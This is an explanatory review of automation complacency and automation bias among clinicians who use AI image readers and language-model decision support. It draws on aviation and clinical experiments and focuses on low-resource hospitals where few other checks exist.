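# Automation complacency and misdiagnosis when clinicians defer to AI in low-resource hospitals

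## What are automation complacency and redundancy in a hospital?

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because one expects it to be right. The idea comes from aviation, where psychologists studied how people's attention changes when a computer takes over monitoring. Hospitals now have the same problem. Doctors, nurses and clinical officers (mid-level practitioners who diagnose and treat patients, in Kenya after a three-year diploma) increasingly work with software that reads X-rays or comments on their notes. When the software is wrong, the patient's safety depends on another person or system catching the error.

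Redundancy is an additional person, test or system that can catch an error before it harms the patient. A large teaching hospital has a good deal of it, but a district hospital with one clinician on duty may have almost none. A clinician who checks too little can therefore do far more harm there.

### The errors and their names

Automation bias is closely related to complacency and means giving automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants. A doctor who has watched an image reader get films right for months shows complacency if, at the end of a long shift, he stops opening the ones it marks as normal. A colleague shows automation bias if she opens the film and sees a shadow, but drops her own reading because the software gave a low score. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment in which radiologists similarly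 followed wrong categories that they believed an AI had suggested. Long experience weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

The literature does not consistently distinguish automation complacency from automation bias. The US health-research agency AHRQ treats complacency as poor monitoring and bias as over-reliance, especially under time pressure. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) applies "automation bias" to clinicians who stop looking for confirming evidence, which other writers would call complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experimental work and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. It found them in experts as well as novices. The word "complacent" should not imply a character flaw. Alberdi et al. argue that errors attributed to complacency often come from more complicated reasoning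 under uncertainty.

The resulting mistakes come in two forms. One is the commission error, in which a clinician acts on wrong advice from the system. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients then received unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

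An omission error occurs when a clinician misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing in Latin American hospitals, gives the example of a novice who puts off reporting a patient's slow deterioration because "the system did not flag anything". *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert or a low-risk score as active reassurance.

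Much of this vocabulary goes back to work for NASA in the 1990s. Skitka, in *Automation*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to. Half had a computer aid that announced all but six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it, although the gauges showed every event and the experimenters had warned that the aid was imperfect. Overall, the aid still helped, and students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with about 84 for those who didn't. Both results matter for hospitals, because a tool can raise average performance and also cause misses that would not have happened without it.

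Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, which is rejecting advice they should accept. The same nursing essay describes a ward nurse who, after weeks of false sepsis alarms, dismisses each new one by reflex. Over-reliance is accepting advice that should be rejected. Calibrated trust lies between the two and matches how often the system is right on the task at hand.

### Image readers and language models

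Two kinds of software matter most here, and both count as clinical decision support, meaning software that advises on diagnosis, tests or treatment.

An AI image reader analyzes a picture, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram, and returns a score, a category or a mark on the suspicious area. Films that score below a chosen threshold come back without a flag. A missed pneumonia therefore looks the same as a healthy chest on the results screen, so omission errors are a natural concern.

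A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can answer questions and comment on clinical notes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an LLM built into the electronic record system of 16 Kenyan clinics. The clinical officer documents the consultation as usual, the model comments on the entry, and a red alert appears when the model flags something as wrong or harmful. The model cost about four US cents per patient. Older rule-based tools needed a lot of data entry and followed rigid logic, whereas an LLM can work from free text.

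An LLM of this kind is also limited by the free text it receives, because it never examines the patient. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a discharge algorithm that sends home a patient who cannot walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs, which the record does not mention. Similarly, an LLM cannot take into account that a child has stopped drinking if the clinician does not type it. Fluent, assured prose may also make people defer more than a bare score would. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

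### One child, two hospitals

An invented case illustrates how these errors interact with the checks around them. A three-year-old girl with bacterial pneumonia has had a fever and a cough for four days and is breathing fast. Her chest X-ray shows a faint haze beside the heart, which could be pneumonia, the thymus (a gland that is normally large in small children), or an effect of her twisting as the radiographer took the picture. The image reader gives the X-ray a low score. The clinician types "chest X-ray normal" into the record, and the LLM, working from that entry, suggests that she has a viral illness and can go home with paracetamol.

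Two systems now appear to agree, but only because the second repeated the first one's mistake. A check is independent if its errors are unrelated to those of the first decision, so the LLM's comment is not an independent check.

In a well-staffed hospital there are six further chances to catch the error. The first is senior review, in which a paediatrician examines the girl, sees the skin drawing in below her ribs with each breath, and treats her for pneumonia whatever the score was. A radiologist then reports on the film as a second reader, which is a person or system that interprets the same case again. The laboratory runs a malaria test, a blood count and a blood culture. A pharmacist checks the prescription against her weight and diagnosis. This check is much better at catching a tenfold dosing error than a missed pneumonia, though a good pharmacist might ask why such a sick child is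 getting only paracetamol. If she is still there in the evening, the day team hands her over to the night team, and someone new to the case may wonder why a child with a normal film is breathing so fast. The last chance is follow-up, when a nurse telephones, the family comes back in two days, or the hospital recalls her after the radiologist's late report.

None of these checks is perfect, even in a rich country. Australian emergency departments can wait more than four hours for an X-ray report, according to *Radiologist workforce challenges and the burden of image interpretation in Ghana*, and by then the girl may be home. Some of the checks are themselves automated. In the experiment that *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports, correct alerts from a prescribing system cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%.

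Adding people does not necessarily add redundancy either. In a second experiment, Skitka compared students working alone with students in crews of two, where the co-pilot shared the monitoring but also had many multiplication problems to solve. The second person reduced neither omission nor commission errors. Students in a flight simulator work in very different conditions from doctors on a ward round, but a registrar with twenty other patients is in a position somewhat like the co-pilot's.

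One fault can defeat several checks at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Janhonen and colleagues recount how doctors once irradiated infants to shrink "enlarged" thymus glands. Anatomists had based the normal size on the bodies of poor children. Disease and malnutrition had shrunk those children's glands, so healthy glands looked too big. The treatment sharply raised the infants' risk of thyroid and breast cancer. A second opinion would have helped little, since the second doctor had presumably learned the same wrong norm.

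Now suppose the girl's mother brings her at night to a district hospital where one clinical officer is on duty. For senior review, the officer has to telephone a doctor in another town, who may not answer. There is no radiologist. The laboratory technician went home at five and left a box of rapid malaria tests. An assistant in the dispensary hands over whatever the prescription lists. The clinical officer sends the girl home, so she is not discussed at the morning handover, which covers only patients on the ward. She will be seen again only if her mother decides that she is worse and can find the bus fare.

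The clinical officer ordered the film, looked at it, typed the note and read the LLM's reply. AHRQ calls the clinician who reviews AI output the "final filter" and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. In this hospital, no one else checks the output, and the clinical officer has other patients waiting.

The Kenyan trial took place in primary care, so applying it to a district hospital is an extension, and hospital patients are generally sicker. Still, fever is common in such clinics. Agweyu and colleagues classed 60% of their patients as having febrile or infectious illness, and almost a quarter of all patients were under five. They also note that clinicians at this level often face complex decisions without being able to consult a senior colleague. They cite a figure that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among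 people who had already reached the health system.

### How many people and machines there are

National counts of staff and scanners show how far the district hospital's missing checks reflect a general shortage. The staff densities below are 2023 estimates from *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (2026), part of the Global Burden of Disease study. The radiologist densities come from *Characteristics and Distribution of Radiologists in Saudi Arabia*, and the scanner densities come from a trade article, *Closing the cancer imaging gap with pragmatic innovation*.

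| Resource | Poorer settings | Richer settings |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors per 10,000 people | 2.9 (sub-Saharan Africa) | 36.5 (high-income countries) |
| Nurses per 10,000 | 14.5 (sub-Saharan Africa) | 121.8 (high-income countries) |
| Pharmacists and assistants per 10,000 | 1.8 (sub-Saharan Africa) | 16.8 (high-income countries) |
| Other health workers per 10,000 | 8.5 (sub-Saharan Africa) | 313.8 (high-income countries) |
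| Radiologists per million | 1.7 (Ghana); under 1 in several other African countries | 127 (European Union) |
| CT scanners per million | 0.7 (low-income countries) | 38.8 (high-income countries) |

The "other health workers" row is the table's closest measure of laboratory access, but it is a rough one. It includes clinical officers, physiotherapists and care aides as well as laboratory and imaging technicians, so the gap of more than thirty to one can't be read as a gap in laboratories. Pakistan has 8.4 doctors per 10,000 people, which is more than sub-Saharan Africa as a whole but less than a quarter of the density in high-income countries.

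Senior review is harder to measure. *Medical specialists in LMICs*, a 2026 systematic review, found 36 papers on the scarcity of specialists in low-income countries, but 19 concentrated on surgeons and anaesthetists. Paediatricians, whom the girl needs, get less attention. The review cites surgeon densities of 1.4 per 100,000 people in Nigeria and 0.3 in Tanzania.

A hospital can have a working X-ray machine but no specialist to read the films. *An audit of licenced radiological equipment and personnel in Botswana* found public X-ray units in all ten regions of the country, with seven regions meeting the World Health Organization's recommended number. In South Africa, a report can take up to ten days, and most X-rays never get one, according to the Ghanaian paper on radiologist shortages. AI image readers are meant to fill this gap, but without a specialist reading the same films, nobody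 is likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

The shortage is partly due to a lack of paid posts. WHO's *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* estimates that the region has 46% of the health workforce it needs, yet 943,000 trained health workers were unemployed in 2024. Some hospitals that lack a second clinician may have an unemployed one living nearby.

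### "Low-resource" describes a setting

A national average can overstate or understate the staffing at a particular hospital. Our World in Data notes that health workers concentrate in cities, so a country's average density doesn't fully show how many are available to people in different places. Brazil has 10.87 radiologists per 100,000 people overall, but *Radiology in Brazil and the global resolution on strengthening medical imaging* reports 13.18 in the southeast and fewer than 5 in the north. A private hospital in Nairobi or Lagos can have all six of the checks in the girl's case.

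"Low-resource" therefore refers here to where and when a clinician makes a decision, and to what else could still catch a mistake. A small rural hospital in Australia or the United States qualifies on a night when one doctor covers the whole hospital, the laboratory is closed and the radiologist's report will not arrive until morning. It still has forms of redundancy that the district hospital lacks, such as a helicopter, a reliable telephone line or a specialist who will answer a call.

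## When does a clinician trust the AI more than their own judgement?

A clinical officer may see a faint haze on a film that the AI image reader has given a low score, and then has to decide whether to trust the AI or their own reading. According to a rule that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1994, people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own skill. The rule came from experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant, not from studies in hospitals.

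### Trust against self-confidence

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes experiments in which operators ran a plant with three controllers, each of which they could leave on automatic or work by hand. Lee introduced faults and had the operators rate their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A model based on these two ratings and each operator's fixed leaning towards automatic or manual control accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how they used the controllers.

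Trust also takes time to adjust fully. Lee and See report in *Trust in automation* that a fault reduces trust most immediately, and that the remaining effect fades exponentially over later trials. Trust also recovers gradually. If a fault is permanent, trust falls until the operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

The rule is sensible if clinicians know how often the system is right and how often they are right themselves, because they will then pick the better of the two. But both are estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the image reader gets 70 of every 100 small children right, while the officer, who can also watch the child breathe, gets 80 right. The officer's trust in the reader should then be near 70 and their self-confidence near 80.

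| Which estimate is justified? | Trust in the image reader | Self-confidence | Whom the officer follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 80 | Own judgement | Better choice |
| Self-confidence only | 90 | 80 | Image reader | Over-reliance, ten more errors per 100 children |
| Trust only | 70 | 60 | Image reader | Over-reliance, the same ten errors |
| Neither | 90 | 95 | Own judgement | Better choice, by luck |

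In the last row the two mistakes cancel out. They would have reinforced each other if the officer had trusted the image reader at 90 and rated their own skill at 60. An observer can't tell an officer who trusts the image reader too much from one who has too little self-confidence, because both make the same errors. But the first needs to see the image reader's record on toddlers, while the second needs to see their own record.

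If the image reader is better than the clinician, overconfidence leads to under-reliance instead. In Lee and Moray's (1992) *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances made the plant hard to run by hand. Operators stayed on manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. Lee and See also cite an experiment in which the experimenters modelled the automation on the participants' own behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did, but participants still had more confidence in themselves.

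A single number for trust also can't show whether a clinician trusts the AI more on the tasks it does well. An image reader might be excellent at finding tuberculosis in adults but poor at telling a toddler's thymus from pneumonia. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between such functions. An officer who doesn't distinguish between them could trust the AI about the right amount on average, but far too much for the three-year-old with the haze beside her heart.

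Correcting people's self-confidence may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on AI. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports experiments in which researchers tried to bring people's self-confidence into line with their real accuracy. This reduced under-reliance on the AI but had no significant effect on over-reliance or overall accuracy. People tended to follow whichever judgement had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's, so when the AI's confidence did not match its correctness, those who had received the intervention made more errors than those who had not.

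### Where the attention goes

The rule about trust and self-confidence describes a choice between the clinician's answer and the software's, but much complacency involves no such choice. A doctor who stops opening the films that the software marks as normal never forms an answer of their own to compare with it.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain this as a matter of attention. A person with several jobs has to divide their attention among them, and monitoring an automated system competes with the tasks they must do by hand. If the system is nearly always right, a check nearly always finds nothing. A clinician who opens 50 films labelled "normal" to find one mistake takes time from waiting patients to check 49 that were labelled correctly. Skipping the checks is a reasonable use of time from the clinician's point of view, but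 it leaves the one mistake undetected.

Complacency requires both a reliable system and competing work. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, in which operators who had highly reliable automation and several other tasks became worse at noticing when it failed. In hospitals, clinicians can therefore check a better AI image reader less than a mediocre one. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency.

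How a system reports also affects how much people trust it. Some automation warns of a problem, and some indicates that everything is normal, so the person acts only when that indication stops. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people were more cautious with the first kind. An AI image reader that returns a film without a flag works like the second kind, so its misses probably get less scrutiny than its false alarms.

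The attention account fits monitoring better than it fits diagnosis. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the literature and found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnostic task in which the advice was hard to verify. They linked the bias to the mental effort a decision requires and did not think multitasking was necessary for it. If they are right, an officer with only one patient to see can still defer too much, because deciding whether a haze is pneumonia takes skill the officer may not have.

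Some errors also persist after a proper check. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* mentions earlier experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. Inattention in the everyday sense can't explain this, although people may look at a number without taking it in.

### Goddard's experiment with British doctors

Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, tested several of these causes on 26 British general practitioners (GPs). Each GP worked through 20 written cases online, typing a prescription for each and rating their confidence in it. They then saw advice from a simulated decision support system and could change their answer. They could not reread the case, because Goddard wanted to avoid improvements that came only from a second look.

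The advice was right in 14 of each doctor's 20 cases and wrong in the other six. Goddard chose 70% accuracy partly because an aviation study had suggested that people become more vigilant when a system is less reliable than that. Few earlier healthcare studies had reported how often their systems were right.

The advice raised the share of correct prescriptions from 50.4% to 58.3%. After seeing it, the GPs corrected 68 wrong answers but abandoned 27 right ones. Those 27 were 5.2% of all 520 decisions and 17.3% of the 156 cases in which the advice was wrong. The 17.3% understates how often wrong advice swayed GPs who were initially right, because the 156 cases include some in which the GP was already wrong. If the GPs were initially right in about half of those cases, as they were overall, they abandoned roughly a third of their right answers there.

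The GPs were also poor at telling good advice from bad. Of the 95 changes that made a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, 28.4% were for the worse, close to the roughly 30% expected if they had followed the advice regardless of its quality. The net benefit seems to have come mostly from the system being right more often than they were, and much less from their ability to judge its advice.

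The 18 GPs who said afterwards that they trusted the simulator changed more answers than the eight who distrusted it. They also made more changes from right to wrong, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Trust in decision support in general made no difference. Distrust did not fully protect GPs. Four called the simulator unreliable, but all four changed some answers after seeing its advice, and two of them changed answers that had been right.

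GPs were less confident in the answers they went on to change (an average of 3.76 on a six-point scale) than in the ones they kept (4.5). Seeing the advice also made them slightly more confident overall, which is worrying given how often the advice was wrong.

Goddard then looked at trust and confidence together. Trust had a significant effect on how many answers a GP changed, confidence did not, and the two did not interact. She concluded that the results did not support a trade-off between them. That may be too harsh on Lee and Moray, because a rule that subtracts self-confidence from trust requires only two separate effects in opposite directions, not an interaction. On average, GPs with high trust and low confidence changed the most answers and those with low trust and high confidence changed the fewest, which fits the rule. The test was also crude, as Goddard acknowledges. She asked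 about trust once, at the end, and averaged each doctor's confidence over 20 cases, whereas the rule applies to individual decisions.

GPs with more years in practice changed fewer answers after receiving advice, with a correlation of −0.61. But they were not significantly more accurate than less experienced GPs before or after the advice, and they were no more confident in their first answers. They seem to have been less willing to change their answers in general, which protects against bad advice but also reduces the benefit of good advice.

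The study was small, and doctors who volunteer for a computer experiment may like computers more than their colleagues do. A mailing company sent the invitation to about 3,000 GPs, of whom 119 opened it and 23 clicked through to the study. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the 27 losses may reflect ordinary second thoughts.

### The wider evidence, and the puzzle of time pressure

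Goddard's thesis includes a systematic review of 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields. She and colleagues published a version of the review in 2012. She pooled four healthcare experiments, three on reading electrocardiograms and one on nurses checking drug infusion orders. Participants given wrong computer advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 opportunities, compared with 172 of 407 for those without it. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

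In four other studies, people abandoned a right answer after consulting a computer in 6% to 11% of cases. Some researchers looked for automation bias and found none. In one of their studies, the software generally put false marks in different places than human readers would have, so the readers could easily dismiss them. Wrong advice is presumably much harder to reject when it matches a mistake the clinician was already inclined to make.

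On experience, the review separates two things that are easy to confuse. People with little experience of the task tended to follow wrong advice more often, though they also gained the most from the system overall. Experience of the system is different. In one study of complacency, people who knew a particular system better monitored it less well. A clinician's tenth year of practice may therefore help while the tenth month with the same image reader makes things worse. (Mammography readers show the first of these effects strongly.)

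The evidence on workload and time pressure is contradictory. Several studies in the review suggest that people rely more on automated advice when their workload is heavy, and one aviation study suggested the same of time pressure. But another study found that people performed better on harder trials, apparently because they inspected the data more closely. A third found that the link between workload and complacency depended on how prone to complacency the person already was. Goddard planned to test the effect of time pressure on prescribing by giving half of her GPs only 20 to 30 seconds per decision, but she had to drop this part of the experiment because too few GPs signed up.

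*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a later experiment, tested more directly whether complexity and interruptions affect how much prescribers rely on alerts. In it, 120 Australian medical students prescribed for simple cases with three drugs and complex cases with eight, and were interrupted with a dose calculation during some of the simple ones. When the alert system failed to flag a dangerous prescription, 79.2% of students missed it in the uninterrupted simple cases, 79.3% in the interrupted ones and 75.0% in the complex ones. Neither complexity nor interruption had a detectable effect.

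One interruption is very different from a ward with 40 patients, and the students could take their time. Their error rate was also already so high that added pressure could not have raised it much. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a hospital can fix over-reliance just by giving its clinicians fewer patients, though there are other good reasons to do so.

### Alone on the night shift

Lee's operators, Goddard's GPs and the Australian students all took part in simulations in rich countries, with no patient at risk. Applying their results to a clinical officer in a district hospital requires several inferences, some less certain than others.

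The lack of feedback is probably the most important difference. Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. Lee and See describe how people may monitor highly trusted automation less, so their trust can keep growing even if it occasionally fails. In the pasteurization plant, a serious failure eventually became obvious, but if the girl's pneumonia is missed and her mother takes her to another hospital, or she dies at home, the officer who sent her away may never hear of it. False alarms are much easier to notice, because the officer examines the child and finds her well. Over a year, the officer would learn a lot about the image reader's false alarms and very little about its misses, and would probably come to trust a "normal" result too much. Experiments on industrial automation support this feedback loop, but extending it to missed diagnoses in low-resource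 hospitals is an inference.

The same lack of feedback affects self-confidence. An officer who doesn't hear about missed diagnoses can't learn their own error rate either, and might end up too confident or not confident enough. Poor feedback therefore may not increase deference in every case, but it does make both estimates in Lee and Moray's rule less reliable.

Having nobody to ask could also increase deference. Lee and See cite a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance less among drivers in an unfamiliar city, who were less confident in their ability to find the way, than among drivers in a city they knew. An officer facing a rare childhood illness without a paediatrician is in a similar position to the drivers in the unfamiliar city. The comparison should not extend to everything the officer does, since someone who treats malaria every day may be quite sure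 of their own judgement about it. Having a colleague present does not guarantee protection against deference either, as Skitka's two-person crews showed. None of the experiments above measured the effect of isolation on clinicians in a low-resource hospital.

Lacking other tests may increase a clinician's trust in the AI more than lacking a colleague to consult. Lyell and Coiera associate automation bias with advice that is hard to verify, and most advice is hard to verify at night when the laboratory is closed and the radiologist is in another town. This is also an inference, though a fairly direct one. The claim that overload causes deference is weaker, because results are mixed even in rich countries.

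The British results suggest that junior staff would defer more, but they don't apply directly to clinical officers. Goddard measured years of clinical experience among fully qualified GPs. A clinical officer has a shorter training than a doctor but may have 20 years of practice, and Goddard's data can't show whether training or experience would affect deference more.

Fluent LLM text may make people defer to it. This has not been tested directly, but *Are You Really Sure?* offers some indirect support. It found that people follow the more confident party, and an LLM can write a wrong answer in the same assured style as a right one. Assured wording may not persuade everyone equally, though. In older research that Lee and See discuss, dominant people liked software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while more submissive people preferred tentative wording.

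Fear of blame is the other social pressure, and its effect depends on what the AI has advised. *Confidence in AI in general practice* argues that fear of missed diagnoses, litigation and complaints makes GPs more vulnerable to false-positive AI results. It cites research on AI for skin cancer in which only 10% of GPs disagreed with the system when it was wrong. But if the AI wrongly reports a normal result, fear of missing a diagnosis should make the clinician more careful.

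Accountability can also help. In two of the studies Goddard reviewed, holding people accountable made them more vigilant. In a third, outside pressure had no effect, but people who felt accountable made fewer errors. A clinical officer who overrides a red alert may worry that the alert will stay in the record beside their name, regardless of their legal liability. How often that worry changes a decision in a district hospital is unknown, and may well depend on whether the hospital punishes mistakes or discusses them.

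## How often does wrong AI advice become a wrong diagnosis in experiments?

Published estimates range from 0.2% to 80%. The lowest is a percentage of all diagnoses made by pathologists in China who read lung slides with an AI that was nearly always right. The highest, from a radiology experiment, is a percentage of only the cases in which an LLM had given a wrong diagnosis. Both figures are accurate, but a hospital could be badly wrong if it took either as its own risk.

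### Forty-four physicians in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the experiment closest to a low-resource hospital, a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians diagnosed written cases, called vignettes, instead of live patients. They came from several medical institutions, and all had finished a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

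Half of the physicians got ChatGPT's six recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of them. The errors were subtle, but a trained doctor could identify them, according to the trial's registration on MedPath, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored each answer on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

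Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% on this score, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). If every physician finished every case, the unadjusted gap amounts to about 19 fewer correct diagnoses out of 132.

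These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the flawed group was right. If the planted errors did damage only in the three vignettes that contained them, the unadjusted fall of 14.4 points across all six vignettes amounts to about 29 points across those three. If the physicians who never opened ChatGPT were also unaffected, the fall among those who did was around 41 points. These are rough calculations, not results from the trial. For example, a physician who caught one planted error might have stopped trusting the good advice too, and done worse on the other vignettes as a result.

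Twenty hours of training evidently did not prevent the harm. It may still have reduced it, but every participant had taken the course, so, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial can't show what the training achieved. (The trial belongs to a series that includes an earlier study of 60 AI-trained physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, and a later test of a warning nudge, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

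The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so the gap between the two groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit the control group got from correct advice. On the rough calculation above, physicians with flawed advice got about 62% of the three affected vignettes right. The wrong advice lowered their score by 23 percentage points if they would have scored 85% without AI, but by only three if they would have scored 65%. In the second case, nearly all of the gap came from the control group's correct advice.

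Other evidence suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Correct AI support raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold (presumably the odds, not the percentage), and incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

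### Would a colleague have misled them as much?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute the interpretation of the trial. They argue that wrong information from a colleague misleads doctors in the same way, so the lower scores may have little to do with automation.

The trial can't rule out this objection. Its registration defines automation bias as the difference in scores between the two groups, so any effect of wrong advice would have counted, whatever the cause. To separate the two explanations, the researchers needed a group that received the same flawed recommendations, word for word, under a colleague's name. They also needed a group that received the error-free recommendations under that name, because doctors might be more or less willing to follow a colleague in general. Suppose wrong advice lowers scores by 29 points when it comes from ChatGPT. If it lowers them by the same amount when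 it comes from a colleague, the physicians are too ready to take advice, regardless of its source. If a colleague's wrong advice lowers scores by only 15 points, the other 14 points are specific to the AI.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already made this comparison with chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, all from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

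Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and physicians in internal and emergency medicine about 38% better. The label did not significantly affect accuracy in either group, even though radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI. Both cases with wrong advice were misdiagnosed by 42% of the internal and emergency physicians and 28% of the radiologists. Some of them would presumably have missed those cases anyway, but this experiment also lacked a group without advice, so it can't show how many.

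This is good evidence for Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view, but it doesn't settle the matter. The label's effect on the non-radiologists was not far from significance (p = 0.08), and short advice about an X-ray is different from an LLM's fluent paragraphs. The label can also matter in other circumstances. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a related experiment in which all the advice was correct, physicians were most accurate when the advice came with both marks on the image and an AI label.

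Part of the dispute is about what "automation bias" means. A doctor who gives too much weight to wrong advice from an LLM shows automation bias, even if the same doctor would have followed a colleague's wrong advice just as readily. But the cause matters for prevention. If doctors defer to advice in general, teaching them about LLMs' particular weaknesses may help less than having them reach their own diagnosis before they see the advice.

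Even if wrong advice from an AI and from a colleague misleads clinicians equally often per case, they will probably encounter the AI's advice far more often. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians typically ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can show them an answer beforehand. An LLM in the record system can also comment on every patient, while a clinical officer alone at night may have no colleague to ask.

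### Mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, that gave more alarming figures. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a category that they believed a new AI product had suggested. The suggestion was always right in the first ten cases, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but it was wrong in 12 of the remaining 40.

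Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

The experiment used no actual AI, and the ratings had no effect on patients. Readers also had to choose the exact category, and some of their errors may have been between neighbouring categories. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often specialists follow bad advice in a screening clinic.

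Dratsch's experiment tested how readers respond to a wrong suggestion, but in the case of the three-year-old girl with pneumonia, the image reader misses the disease and flags nothing. A small eye-tracking study in the same review is more relevant to her case because it tested this kind of error. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

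### Lung slides, and the choice of denominator

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI they had built for reading lung tissue, without planting any errors. Eight pathologists at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou each read the same 658 real cases twice, once with the AI's answer on the screen and once without it, with a four-week break between readings. That made 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it.

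The AI's answer was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted reads, or 2.3%. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer. But in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, a pathologist who had been right without the AI adopted its error.

Those 12 lost diagnoses are 0.2% of all the assisted reads, 10% of the reads in which the AI was wrong, and 35% of the 34 reads in which the AI was wrong but the pathologist had been right without it. Guo and colleagues report the 0.2% and also report that pathologists ended up sharing 77.5% of the AI's wrong answers. The second figure sounds more alarming, but readers need both to understand the trial.

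How often doctors agree with a wrong AI suggestion is a poor measure of harm unless we know how often they would have given the same answer without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, doctors' diagnoses matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they saw it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when the researchers generated it but hid it. The difference was not statistically significant.

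Clinicians also sometimes diagnose the same case differently when they read it again. In the lung trial, pathologists changed another 20 correct diagnoses to wrong ones when the AI was right, so they can't have been following its mistakes. Some of the 12 changes made when the AI was wrong may also be ordinary inconsistency. The 120 reads with a wrong AI answer come from only 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

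Measuring only how clinicians respond to wrong advice misses under-reliance, the failure to use correct advice, which was much more common in this trial. In 324 reads, the pathologist was wrong both times although the AI was right. Researchers can measure both problems by recording, for every decision, whether the clinician was right before the advice, whether the AI was right, and whether the clinician was right afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* did this for about 1,000 decisions on Barrett's esophagus, a precancerous change in the gullet. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis.

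### From a conditional rate to an overall rate

The overall rate of harm is the conditional rate (the rate of harm when the advice is wrong) multiplied by the share of advice that is wrong. In the lung trial, this is 10% of 2.3%, or 0.23%, which is about two lost diagnoses in every 1,000.

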